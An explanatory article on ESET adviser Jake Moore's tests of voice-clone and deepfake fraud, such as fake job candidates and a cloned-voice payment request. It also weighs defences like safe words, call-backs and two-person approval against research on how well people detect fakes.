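# Jake Moore's advice on defending against deepfake and voice-clone fraud

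## What does Jake Moore recommend, and what is the advice based on?

Jake Moore is Global Cybersecurity Advisor at ESET, a European security software company. He previously spent 14 years working on digital forensics and cybercrime investigations for the UK police, according to *Jake Moore*, his profile on ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity. He uses widely available AI tools to impersonate real people and invent new ones, tests these fakes on real organisations, and bases his talks and practical advice on the results.

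ESET profits from concern about this kind of crime and has sponsored some of Moore's appearances, including his March talk *The Deepfake Interview* (Tech Show London, 2026) and a May episode of the podcast Smashing Security that carried a long interview with him. But readers can follow nearly all of his advice without buying anything from ESET, which makes the conflict of interest milder.

A *deepfake* is a video, image or audio clip that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A *voice clone* is an AI copy of a particular person's voice, built from recordings, that can say anything its operator types. WeLiveSecurity's *Safe word*, a September 2026 article, says a few seconds of audio is enough to make one. ESET's *how to detect deepfakes* also describes face swaps, which lay one person's face over another's, and tools that change a voice in real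 time, so the fake can hold a conversation.

Criminals use these fakes for *social engineering*, which means deceiving people to get money, access or information rather than breaking into systems. They tell old stories, such as that a director needs an invoice paid before the end of the day, or that kidnappers have taken a daughter and want a ransom. With AI, they can add a familiar voice or face.

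Nobody has a good count of losses to deepfake fraud. The FBI puts what Americans lost to AI-related crime in 2025 at more than $893 million, according to Bacon (2026), in *AI is giving hackers an edge*, but that category includes more than deepfakes. In a survey of security chiefs by the research firm Gartner, 41% reported social engineering attempts on an employee's phone call in the past year, and 36% reported them on a video call, according to Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*. These figures count attempts, not losses. The sample was 297 senior security leaders, and Heaton (2026), in *Stop training staff to spot the fake*, warns smaller firms that these leaders work for large organisations.

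In a survey by the phone-security company Hiya, cited by WeLiveSecurity, one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past 12 months. That figure is uncertain because people fooled by such a call would not know to report it. Individual cases give a better idea of the stakes. US prosecutors accuse three men of using deepfakes of chief executives and lawyers to trick employees into wiring over $129 million, according to *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026).

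### The advice, by date

Moore published his main list for businesses on 22 November 2023, in an article for ESET called "Your voice is my password". He tells owners to:

- take no shortcuts in company policy;
- verify people and processes, which means double-checking a payment request with the person who seems to be making it, and having two employees sign off as many transfers as possible;
- keep up with new technology, and update training and defences to match;
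- run ad hoc awareness training for all staff;
- use multi-layered security software.

The article has another list for individuals, aimed largely at SIM swaps, in which an attacker gets a victim's phone number moved to a SIM card the attacker holds. Moore advises people to share less personal information, and with fewer people, and to watch for phishing messages. He also recommends setting a PIN on their phone account if the provider offers one, and turning on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for WhatsApp and any other service that offers it.

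In 2026 he added advice on checking who somebody is:

- At the RSAC 2026 security conference in San Francisco, he told organisations to assume that an attacker can manipulate video and to combine several signals of identity, such as a known device, a location and a passkey (a login credential that a device stores). They should also test their systems against synthetic media and train staff to verify identity through independent channels. The report of the talk is Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026*.
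- In May, in Smashing Security's *Meta sees everything, Copy Fail, and a deepfake gets hired* (2026), he recommended "a good old-fashioned phone call", meeting people in real life, and never hiring anyone purely remotely.
- In June, in HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*, he again told employers to meet candidates in person at some point, and advised against building a company's defences around detection software, because he had eventually fooled every tool he tried.

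Moore's 2023 advice to double-check and his 2026 advice to use an independent channel are essentially the same. He now applies this advice to job candidates and bank customers as well as to payments.

Some of the advice associated with Moore comes from others. The safe word, a secret word that relatives agree on in advance and a caller must give, comes from WeLiveSecurity and is not on any of the lists above. Sievers (2026), in *Beating 261 competitors*, credits Moore with a list of visual giveaways from ESET's detection guide, such as over-smooth skin and lips out of step with the speech. But the guide's text does not name him, and it suggests using the kind of detection tool he distrusts. His colleague Raj Kapoor wrote *The grand theft of voice*, ESET's August 2023 article about faked kidnappings.

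### The tests

Moore bases his advice on a handful of tests against targets he picked himself. His successes show that someone with his skills and cheap tools can get past at least one ordinary organisation. Measuring how often such frauds succeed would require results from many targets, including the failures. The published accounts also don't describe Moore repeating a test with the missing check in place, so no defence has a measured result. Most of his recommendations are sensible inferences from what went wrong, but the case for them depends on his reasoning.

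Kapoor's article led to Moore's 2023 voice test. Kapoor had cloned Moore's voice from online videos. ESET published the result with a warning about its flawed pacing and tone, but Moore was impressed enough to try the same software on a small business. The head of the company, whom Moore calls Harry, agreed in advance to the test and to a SIM swap that gave Moore control of Harry's WhatsApp account. Moore cloned Harry's voice from his promotional videos on YouTube.

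Moore waited for a day when Harry was at a business lunch on a nearby island. The company's financial director, "Sally", then received a voice message in her usual WhatsApp thread with her boss. It mentioned where he was and asked her to pay £250 to a new contractor, whose bank details would follow. Within 16 minutes the money was in Moore's personal account. (He refunded it.)

Sally said afterwards that she had had "more than enough" verification. Her confidence is understandable, because the number was Harry's, the story matched the day's events and the voice sounded like him. But the voice and the number both reached her through one WhatsApp account, which Moore controlled. His write-up for ESET doesn't mention a check with Harry by another route or a second signature, the two payment checks on his list. The company has since added safeguards. A financial director may well approve £250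 with little scrutiny, and the test doesn't show whether £25,000 would have gone out as quickly.

A criminal may not need the SIM swap. Moore received a WhatsApp message from a business account that somebody had set up in the name of his friend, an executive at an IT company. According to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026), a fake WhatsApp identity and a cloned voice also helped to trigger $108 million in transfers at the Italian bank Fideuram, of which about €36 million remained unrecovered.

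For his next project, Moore persuaded Jason Gault, who runs a UK recruitment agency with around 40 employees, to take part. Nobody else he approached would agree, according to it-sa 365, a German security trade platform. The project started with a bet that Moore could get into Gault's office without authorisation. Using a copy of Gault's staff pass, he walked in, posed for the surveillance cameras and got an employee to photograph him with his feet on the boardroom table. He used no AI, and no employee checked what a stranger was doing there.

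Gault then let Moore try to break into his LinkedIn account. Moore got in quickly and asked to keep control of it for 48 hours, while Gault left for a holiday in Tenerife. Gault is a keen racing cyclist, so Moore made a fake video in which Gault stopped at a Spanish restaurant with other riders and announced that he was going to cycle to Australia. As with Harry's lunch, Moore based the lie on something true. This test concerned reputation more than payment. People tend to believe a post because the account is real, and a follower with doubts would have had to contact Gault outside LinkedIn to check.

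In the bank test, Moore used a doctored identity document and a synthetic video to open an account under a fabricated identity. The video passed the liveness check, which is meant to confirm that the customer on camera is a living person. He closed the account immediately and told the bank. Biometric Update mentions a lawyer friend, "Amy", who helped him stay out of legal trouble, but does not mention any prior consent from the bank. According to Moore, the weakness is that most such systems assume the camera feed is real. The process lacked a signal that did not depend on the images, which is why he advises combining several signals. The test may be older than the 2026 conference, because National Cyber Security Show's *Jake Moore* lists a talk with the same title for 8 April 2025.

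In that talk, Moore also discussed a controlled test of facial recognition with security staff at London's Waterloo Station. He later altered his face in a live camera feed. Human operators saw nothing unusual, but the recognition system identified him as Tom Cruise. This is a way to evade a watchlist, and has little bearing on the frauds that target families and finance departments.

His best-known tests are the two job applications. After seeing a headline about a company that had accidentally hired a North Korean cybercriminal, Moore wondered whether he could get through a remote interview as somebody who did not exist. He invented "Jack Morris", who had an AI-generated face, a CV, a LinkedIn profile and a counterfeit passport. The interviewers at a large IT firm did not know about the experiment, though its chief executive did. Moore did two video interviews as Jack for a sales job, the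 second with two IT staff on the call, and turned down the resulting offer of £38,000 a year.

ESET's chief product officer was unimpressed and told Moore to try it as a woman. His new persona, "Jackie Morris", was a young woman of Asian heritage, so he needed a new voice as well as a new face. Phil Soar, an exhibition organiser who summarised a report in The Times, puts the price of the voice software at $50. Jackie also had an Instagram account with photographs of her husband, Jack, and their dog. She applied for a fixed-term marketing job at £30,000. The company had 262 applicants and invited four to interview. The first round was a conversation with the company's AI avatar. In the live interview, a program listened to the questions and suggested answers to Moore. Jackie got the job. None of the accounts of the test mentions permission from this employer.

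Neither company met its candidate in person or caught the false papers. Beating 261 people does not show how well the method works. Moore told Smashing Security that as Jackie he "tried everywhere" and got a few interviews. Other employers presumably rejected her or never replied, and the success rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many did.

The accounts of these tests also disagree with one another:

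| | Smashing Security (May 2026) | HCAMag (June 2026) | Sievers (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare Jack | No figure | "A matter of hours" | Four months |
| Time to prepare Jackie | Five months | Four months | Another four months |
| When Jack's chief executive agreed | Before the application | Before the application | After Moore had secured an interview |
| Who learned the result | The chief executive, not the interviewers | Neither firm | Not stated |

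Some of these differences probably come from what each writer counted. Moore could have made a CV and a profile in hours and still spent months on the rest, and Sievers includes the time spent building the program that suggested answers. HCAMag's report that neither firm found out may refer only to the hiring staff. In the podcast, Moore says he took the news straight to the chief executive, then argued against telling the interviewers because he did not want them to feel foolish.

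The accounts of when Moore got permission are harder to reconcile. In Sievers's version, Moore already had the interview when he began to worry that he might be committing an offence, and only then approached the managing director. If so, nobody at the firm knew about the test when it picked Jack out. In the podcast, Moore says that he looked for a company that would allow the experiment and got permission from a chief executive he knew, which makes it a little more plausible that he chose a friendly target. The podcast is probably more reliable because it carries his own words, though in an automatic transcript. Sievers also gives Jack the surname Moore, which suggests that the article is somewhat loose with detail.

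Based on these tests, Moore recommends meeting the candidate in person. If the candidate is too far away, he suggests paying a third party to meet them in their own country and check their documents, an arrangement he heard about from a large retail company. Otherwise, he thinks a fraudster could hold a remote job, with a salary and a company laptop, for at least a month before anyone noticed. He told HCAMag he worries more that someone could use the same software to impersonate a known chief executive on a video call, and that the employee on the other end would probably do as they were told.

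## How do safe words, call-backs and second approvals stop an impersonator?

Safe words, call-backs and second approvals each rely on a different limit that a criminal still faces after cloning someone's voice. A safe word tests whether the caller knows something the criminal may not have found out. A *call-back* means ending the contact and ringing the person on a number already known to be theirs, which the criminal usually can't answer. It is a form of *out-of-band verification*, which means checking a request through a different channel from the one it arrived on. *Two-person approval* requires a second employee to sign off a payment before it leaves, so fooling one employee isn't enough.

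People who use these checks don't have to judge whether a voice or face is real, so better cloning software doesn't break the checks. It may, however, make people less likely to think they need to check.

### Safe words

Moore does not appear to have recommended safe words publicly, but WeLiveSecurity and the FBI both have. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises families to create a secret word or phrase, and its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) repeats the advice.

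A good safe word is easy to remember in a panic and hard for a stranger to find out. WeLiveSecurity rules out pets and favourite sports teams because people post about them. The digital-rights group EFF is less strict and suggests an inside joke, or the name of a person or object the family knows well. An odd phrase that has never appeared online is probably the best compromise. The safe word also shouldn't come up in ordinary conversation. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, one editor describes a partner who kept rejecting suggestions by imagining situations where a hostage-taker might say the word by accident.

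Scientific American recommends sharing the safe word in person. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* also allows sharing it through an encrypted messaging service, and suggests storing it in a password manager. Sharing it in person is safer because a message stays on every phone in the group, and encryption doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over one of the accounts.

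The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, advises changing the word if anyone posts even a hint of it. Another Scientific American editor suggested a question that only the family could answer, but a relative typed the answer into a group text, so they had to start again. It also makes sense to change the word after any suspicious call in which somebody said it. The person who receives the call should ask for the word and never say it first.

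The main weakness of a safe word is that people may not ask for it. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, likes safe words but told Scientific American that they depend on people having "the clarity of mind to remember to ask". He and his wife have one, and he recommends quizzing each other now and then because a rarely used word is easy to forget. Jennifer DeStefano, whom scammers targeted with a clone of her 15-year-old daughter's voice, told a US Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a desperate relative to check who they are.

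Fake kidnappings are especially hard to interrupt. In May, a man told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, that a drug cartel had her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. He kept Del Mastro following instructions for five hours, and she wired $5,400 to Mexico (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). The voice was on the line too briefly for her to question it. She could have demanded that the man get a safe word from her daughter, but that is hard to do while a supposed kidnapper is shouting orders. She discovered the fraud when she finally called her daughter, who had been at work all day.

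Some families use safe words. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) ran six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many said they had already agreed on code words with their families, though the researchers give no count, and residents of one facility may not be typical. The researchers point out that a code word helps only if the person recognises that a call is suspicious, which gets harder as fakes improve. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, describes a family that adopted code words after scammers made fake emergency calls to older people in one participant's circle. Neither study measured how often people ask for the word during a real call, or how often asking stops the fraud.

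Safe words suit families better than large companies. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends them for teams as well, with a different word for each group. But a word that 200 employees know won't stay secret for long, and someone has to replace it whenever a colleague leaves. Giving each pair of colleagues their own word would solve that problem, but a firm of 40 people would need 780 words.

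An authenticator app avoids some of this trouble. Ben Guarino, another Scientific American editor, linked his phone and his brother's to the same app code, so both phones show the same six digits, which keep changing. When one brother asks for the number, the other reads out the first three digits, and the one who asked replies with the last three. This lets each prove his identity to the other without having to remember anything.

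A question made up on the spot can also stop an impersonator. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller had Vigna's southern Italian accent and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up (Lepido, 2024, *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*).

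MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits the question with preventing what could have been a major loss. But the executive was already suspicious, because the messages had come from an unfamiliar number and the voice sounded faintly mechanical. The question let the executive settle that doubt quickly, and someone who suspected nothing might not have asked it. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, as Ferrari declined to comment.

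The answer to a question that tests a caller's identity needs to be private. One of LaRubbio's participants got rid of a caller by saying that she had three grandsons and asking which one he was, but a scammer who had looked up the family could have given a name.

### Call-backs

The number for a call-back must come from the recipient's own records, because the attacker controls everything in the message, including any phone number. Callers can also fake the number shown on the screen. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises people to hang up and dial the number they have stored, even if the caller begs them to stay on the line. For a bank or other organisation, the FBI advises looking up the number and calling it directly. The number printed on a bank card is safer than the first result in a web search, which may be fake.

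Attackers often provide the second channel themselves. Since at least 2023, criminals have impersonated senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages, and almost immediately asked their targets to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. A reply on Signal may reassure the target, but it comes from the same criminal. When a known contact gets in touch from a new number or platform, the FBI recommends checking the new details through a platform already confirmed as theirs, or through a trusted source.

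The manager of a bank branch in the United Arab Emirates seems to have fallen for an impersonator in early 2020. He transferred $35 million after a call from what sounded like a director at head office, backed up by emails about a lawyer authorised to coordinate the deal. The voice was a clone and the emails were fake, according to *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025) from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body for England and Wales.

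Call-backs fail when nobody answers, a problem some of LaRubbio's participants raised. WeLiveSecurity says scammers may prefer to strike when the person they are imitating is abroad and not checking their phone. It suggests messaging an existing family group instead. A relative or colleague who is with the person may also be able to help. A company has an easier option, which is to hold the money until somebody gets through.

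### Two-person approval

A second signature protects a company only if the second person checks the request independently. Suppose one employee in five would fall for a fake. If two employees each check the request on their own, both will fall for it about one time in 25. If the first plays the second a convincing voice message and asks for a signature, the odds may stay close to one in five. They may even get worse, because the second employee also has a colleague's word that the request is fine.

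An independent check could mean ringing the supposed requester, or looking for the contract and the purchase order. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, told ICAEW that companies should involve several people in initiating, approving and executing a payment, so that nobody controls the whole process. The Swiss bank UBS advises clients not to let anyone sign alone where possible. Many business bank accounts can be set to require a second approval, so an employee fooled by a fake call can't send the money alone.

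Rank can weaken a second approval, because a junior approver may sign anything the chief executive seems to want, especially if it's urgent. Commerzbank's *Cybercrime in Companies, CEO fraud* tells staff to be wary of any request to bypass the "four-eye principle", the usual name for two-person approval in German business. This rule is useful because staff can apply it without deciding whether the boss on the phone is genuine.

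### The £250 test and the SIM swap

A call-back might not have exposed Moore's fake voice message to Sally, the financial director. If she had rung Harry on the number in her own contacts, as most guidance recommends, the call could have gone to Moore, who had Harry's number after the SIM swap. He could have ignored the call and sent another voice message saying he was busy at lunch.

Sally needed a way to reach Harry that did not depend on his mobile number. She could have tried the company's chat system, or rung whoever was having lunch with him. Email might have worked too, if Moore couldn't use the stolen number to reset the password. ESET's *How can voice cloning and WhatsApp be used for fraud?*, a retelling of the test, advises verifying a payment request with the requester "even twice if necessary". Calling the stolen number twice would have achieved nothing, so the second check should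 go through a different channel. Moore came closer to this advice in his 2026 interview with Smashing Security, where he recommended using "extra platforms to verify who people are".

The other two measures would probably have worked better. Moore could not have given a safe word unless he had found it somewhere, such as in old messages. A second approver who only listened to the voice message would not have helped, but one who asked what job the new contractor had done and who had ordered it might well have stopped the payment.

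Moore also recommends a PIN on the phone account, which gives the phone company a reason to refuse when a stranger asks to move the number, though it won't help if staff skip the check. If someone does take over the number, WhatsApp's two-step verification can still protect the WhatsApp account. WhatsApp normally confirms a new phone by sending a code to the number, so whoever holds the number can register the account. Two-step verification also requires a PIN that the owner has chosen. For two-factor authentication on other services, Moore's article for ESET specifies an authentication app or a hardware device. Codes sent by text would go to the person with the stolen number. The FBI warns that impersonators ask people for their codes, and an owner who reads one out can undo these protections.

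SIM swaps seem to be fairly rare. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 971 complaints about SIM swaps and 24,768 about business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a company's executives or suppliers, typically by email, to redirect payments. The comparison is rough, because a victim may report a SIM swap under the crime it led to, but it suggests that a call to a stored number will usually reach the right person. Such a call would also have exposed the fake WhatsApp Business account used to impersonate Moore's friend, because the friend still had his own number.

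### Two real losses

In March 2019, the chief executive of a UK energy company took a call from someone he believed was his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. According to Gizmodo, the chief executive recognised the slight German accent and the "melody" of the voice, and paid. The money was soon moved on to Mexico and elsewhere.

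The fraudsters then rang twice more, first to say that the parent company had sent the money back and later that day to ask for another payment. By then the chief executive had noticed that no refund had arrived and that the latest call came from an Austrian number, so he refused, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. These two details, which he could check himself, made him suspicious; the voice did not.

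A call to the German boss's known number before the first payment would very likely have prevented the loss. A second signature would have been less certain to work, because the victim ran the company and his staff might have deferred to him. An approver who contacted the parent company's finance department would have had a good chance of stopping the fraud. In ITPro's *Fraudsters use AI voice manipulation to steal £200,000*, Moore responded to the case by urging companies "to include verification techniques before any money is transferred", four years before his own test on Harry's company. The public details come from the insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the companies, so outsiders can't tell what payment rules the firm had.

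The engineering company Arup lost far more. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the UK-based chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected phishing, but then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, all of them fake. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post, for a total of HK$200 million, or $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, Fortune (2024) reported. Police received a report on 29 January, after all 15 transfers had gone through, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

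The employee's first instinct was right. The video call must have felt like confirmation, but the attackers had arranged it, so it was no better evidence than the original message. The extra faces added no assurance because the same criminals controlled them all. The case also counts against the National Cybersecurity Alliance's suggestion to switch to video as an extra check. The alliance reasons that a scammer is less likely to have both a video deepfake and a voice clone. Its advice to ask for the safe word on video too is still worth keeping.

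A call to the finance chief on a number from Arup's own directory would probably have ended the fraud on the first day, and the employee could have made one before any of the 15 transfers. A second approver could also have stopped it, but only by contacting the London office separately, because someone who joined the same video call might have been just as convinced. The press accounts don't mention whether anyone else at Arup approved the transfers.

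### Delay and awkwardness

These checks take time. Buckley told ICAEW that confirming every transaction through a second channel would be prohibitive. He would reserve the check for payments above a certain value and payments to suppliers or parts of the world new to the business. UBS tells clients to verify any change to a business partner's payment instructions, using a phone number they have already validated. The trade credit insurer Allianz Trade (2026) recommends a central list of approved accounts, with a formal approval process for any change to it. Routine payments to listed accounts can then go out as usual.

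A threshold based only on value is easy to avoid because a criminal can ask for less. Moore's £250 would have been below most limits. A rule about new payees would have covered it, because the money was for a new contractor, and would also have covered the Arup transfers if the five accounts were new to the company. For most businesses, the new-payee rule is probably the better one to start with.

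The awkwardness of checking may be harder to deal with than the delay. Few employees want to tell the boss they don't believe it's him, and fraudsters add pressure by demanding speed or secrecy. The caller in 2019 wanted the money within an hour, the Arup message described a secret transaction, and the fake Vigna asked for "utmost discretion". The Ferrari executive had to apologise before asking about the book. Buckley thinks ringing the chief executive back to check a request should now be normal. Managers can make that easier by announcing the rule in advance, rehearsing it with staff and taking the calls politely.

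## How much do staff training and posting less voice and video help?

A payment rule only works if employees remember it while a convincing voice is telling them to hurry. Training can help them remember, and in his 2023 list Moore recommends ad hoc awareness sessions for all staff. He told Smashing Security that people in the security industry tend to know about deepfakes, but that the HR staff who interview candidates may not, or may not expect to encounter one. He thinks the interviewers who offered his invented candidate a job probably weren't looking for flaws.

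Training can teach staff to spot flaws in a fake or to follow a checking procedure whatever they see and hear. Most of the research is about spotting flaws, and its results are mostly discouraging.

### Signs of a fake

One popular test is to ask the person on a video call to pass a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt a face swap. Fortune (2025) describes an interviewer who tried this on a job candidate whose face was blurring at the edges. The candidate ignored two requests, and the interviewer ended the call.

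Moore warns against relying on the trick of asking a candidate to put a hand in front of their face. In 2025, doing this made his software fail and show his real face. By 2026, the software responded by freezing on an image from a couple of seconds earlier, which looked like a bad connection. A refusal or a well-timed freeze is still a good reason to stop and check, but passing the test doesn't prove that the candidate's face is real.

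Poor picture quality isn't much help in spotting a fake either. Moore's fake looked too good for an ordinary video call, so he made the picture worse. The interviewers overlooked any faults because remote calls often go wrong.

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) lists cues that listeners in earlier studies reported using to detect cloned voices, including background noise, flat intonation, odd pronunciation and unnatural pauses. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners often mentioned background noise, but that it had no significant effect on their performance. They advise ignoring it. In their study, the best listeners paid more attention to the pace of speech than the worst ones did.

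Barrington and colleagues also suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking, because listeners did somewhat better with longer clips and unscripted ones. The advice is sensible, but a caller who uses software to change his voice live can answer questions as naturally as anyone.

### How well people spot fakes

Barrington and colleagues ran two main experiments with 604 listeners and voice clones of 220 people. In one, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time, although they rarely confused two real people with similar voices. In the other, listeners judged whether a single voice was real or AI-generated. They identified about 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

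The 80% figure is more relevant to fraud, because an employee who picks up the phone wonders whether the caller is the boss, not whether the voice is computer-generated. It may be too high. In *VIPBench* (2026), a similar test with 1,290 listeners, the equivalent figure appears to be about 59%.

These listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas Sally knew her boss's voice well. Familiarity may not help much, though. Gohsen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and judged it correctly only 37% of the time.

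For the largest listening study so far, Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. The players did worst on voices from commercial services, catching 61% of them. Those services are also among the easiest for a criminal to use. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.)

Video is no safer than voice. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities. The viewers caught barely half of the clips from recent video generators. They caught only 25% of the clips from one generator, about the same rate at which they called real clips fake, so they effectively couldn't tell its output from real footage.

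Those clips were entirely AI-generated, unlike the face swaps in Moore's job interviews. But the volunteers also judged some face swaps from older collections, and caught 130 of 188 clips made with FaceFusion but only 20 of 46 made with InSwapper. People did better overall in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), another video study, but they made more mistakes on deepfakes than on real clips and were equally confident about both.

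| Study | Material | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video, recent generators | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Video | 72% | 79% |

Two smaller studies had worse results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people who listened to recordings of scam calls were right only 37.5% of the time. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the synthetic parts of recordings and did worse than chance on speech that was synthetic throughout. Both samples are too small for a precise figure.

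People in all these experiments were concentrating on the clips, so victims of a real fraud may well do worse. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 listeners a simple memory task to do at the same time and found no general loss of accuracy. But a memory task doesn't reproduce the stress of a call from someone who claims to have kidnapped your daughter.

Mistaking real voices for fakes matters too. Players recognised 72.7% of genuine recordings in a similar game in 2021, compared with 64.1% in Müller and Choong's later version. Scores on fakes were nearly the same in both. People seem to have become more suspicious of recordings without getting better at detecting fakes.

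Suppose a finance team takes 1,000 calls, one of them fake, and judges them as accurately as those players did. The team would wrongly suspect about 360 genuine callers and have a 29% chance of missing the fake. Real employees would suspect far fewer callers because nobody has just asked them to look for fakes, but they would probably also miss more fakes.

Graham Cluley, who hosts Smashing Security, told Moore he worried that recruiters would turn away genuine applicants who had an unfamiliar accent or a cheap webcam. Moore replied that this was when he would go and meet them in person. That's a good answer, because a genuine applicant who is wrongly suspected then has to attend a meeting but doesn't lose the job.

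### Can people learn to spot them?

Short training does little to help people recognise cloned voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 listeners about 12 minutes of speech labelled as human or AI. On the better clones, their scores were equivalent to an unbiased listener getting about 55% right before training and 57% after, a difference that could easily be chance. They also became more likely to call any voice AI-generated. Brain recordings showed new differences in how the listeners processed the two kinds of speech, so a longer course might help more. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), a larger experiment in English and Mandarin also found that hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

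Practice with feedback helps a little. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds reached 71%. Accuracy stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may reflect weaker players giving up.

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge two sets of 40 videos, gave them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set and from 60% to 68% on the other. The improvement was small given that participants had already seen the answers, and memory may explain much of it. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

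The most encouraging training results are for still photographs of faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 524 people a short video lesson and some practice questions. The training covered either fakes in general or the specific image generator used in the test. With single images from GPT-5, the specific lesson raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, while the general one made almost no difference. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, another image generator, the general lesson reduced accuracy from 88% to 81%, mainly because people started rejecting real photographs. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their scores had not fallen significantly.

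People can learn to recognise the faults of a particular generator and remember them, but an employer doesn't know which generator a criminal will use. General lessons are more realistic, but they risk making staff suspicious of everything. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an experiment with 184 people and an untrained control group, a short lesson raised accuracy by less than four points and made people worse at recognising real faces.

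### Training people to check

No published trial seems to have tested whether training makes employees call back when a deepfaked boss asks for money. The nearest evidence comes from phishing tests, in which companies send fake scam emails to their own staff and count how many fall for them.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme of this kind, in which employees received feedback immediately after a mistake. Susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. Training may not explain the whole drop, because about a quarter of employees were away on holiday in any given week during the summer. At least 35.5% of employees still fell for an email at some point, which is a serious limitation for payment fraud, where one mistake can cost millions.

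New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing attacks. Companies should therefore train people when they join rather than wait for the next ad hoc session.

What the training teaches also seems to matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher on 355 students, faculty and staff at a university. Some received more training in rules about phishing, and others received mindfulness training, which encourages people to think about a message before acting on it. Ten days later, the researchers sent everyone a fake email asking for their university login. The mindfulness group was less likely to fall for it than either the rules group or a group with no training. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that teaching people to pause may help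 more than giving them another list of warning signs.

Phishing results apply only partly to calls, because an employee can take time to think about an email, while a caller can argue, plead or pull rank. The habit of stopping to check through another channel is most likely to carry over, since it is the same for an email, a voice message or a video meeting. Digital Ready, a Tasmanian government programme for businesses, recommends this kind of training, in which staff learn to use only trusted methods of communication and take longer over urgent requests.

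Companies also have to decide what to tell people who fail a test. Moore didn't want his interviewers told, and compared them to employees who feel bad after clicking a link in a phishing exercise. Instead, he uses the recordings in talks to HR staff, with faces blurred and voices changed. This was kind, but the people who most needed the lesson didn't get it. Private feedback without blame would probably have been better. A drill can also let staff practice the right response. For instance, a manager could make an odd payment request and then thank the employee who insists on calling back.

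### Posting less

When Moore advised people in 2023 to share less personal information, he gave addresses and phone numbers as examples but didn't mention recordings, even though he had just cloned Harry's voice from promotional videos. ICAEW advises people to limit what they share publicly to reduce the risk of a deepfake, but accepts that an online presence is hard to avoid in some roles.

Posting fewer recordings has limited value because cloning software needs little audio. Barrington and colleagues made each clone from two recorded responses, probably less than a minute of speech. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also reports that listeners could not reliably distinguish real voices from clones made with cheap software and limited audio.

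*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats a claim that three seconds of audio can produce an 85% voice match, but a match score doesn't measure how many listeners the clone would fool.

More audio can make a voice clone more convincing. Yang and colleagues' listeners found clones harder to identify when the software had trained on a story of about 90 seconds than when it had used only a short sample. Gohsen and colleagues collected at least an hour of speech from each newsreader they cloned, and mention that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs suggests a minimum of 30 minutes. But Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, which needs much less audio, so a criminal could clone a voice without a long recording.

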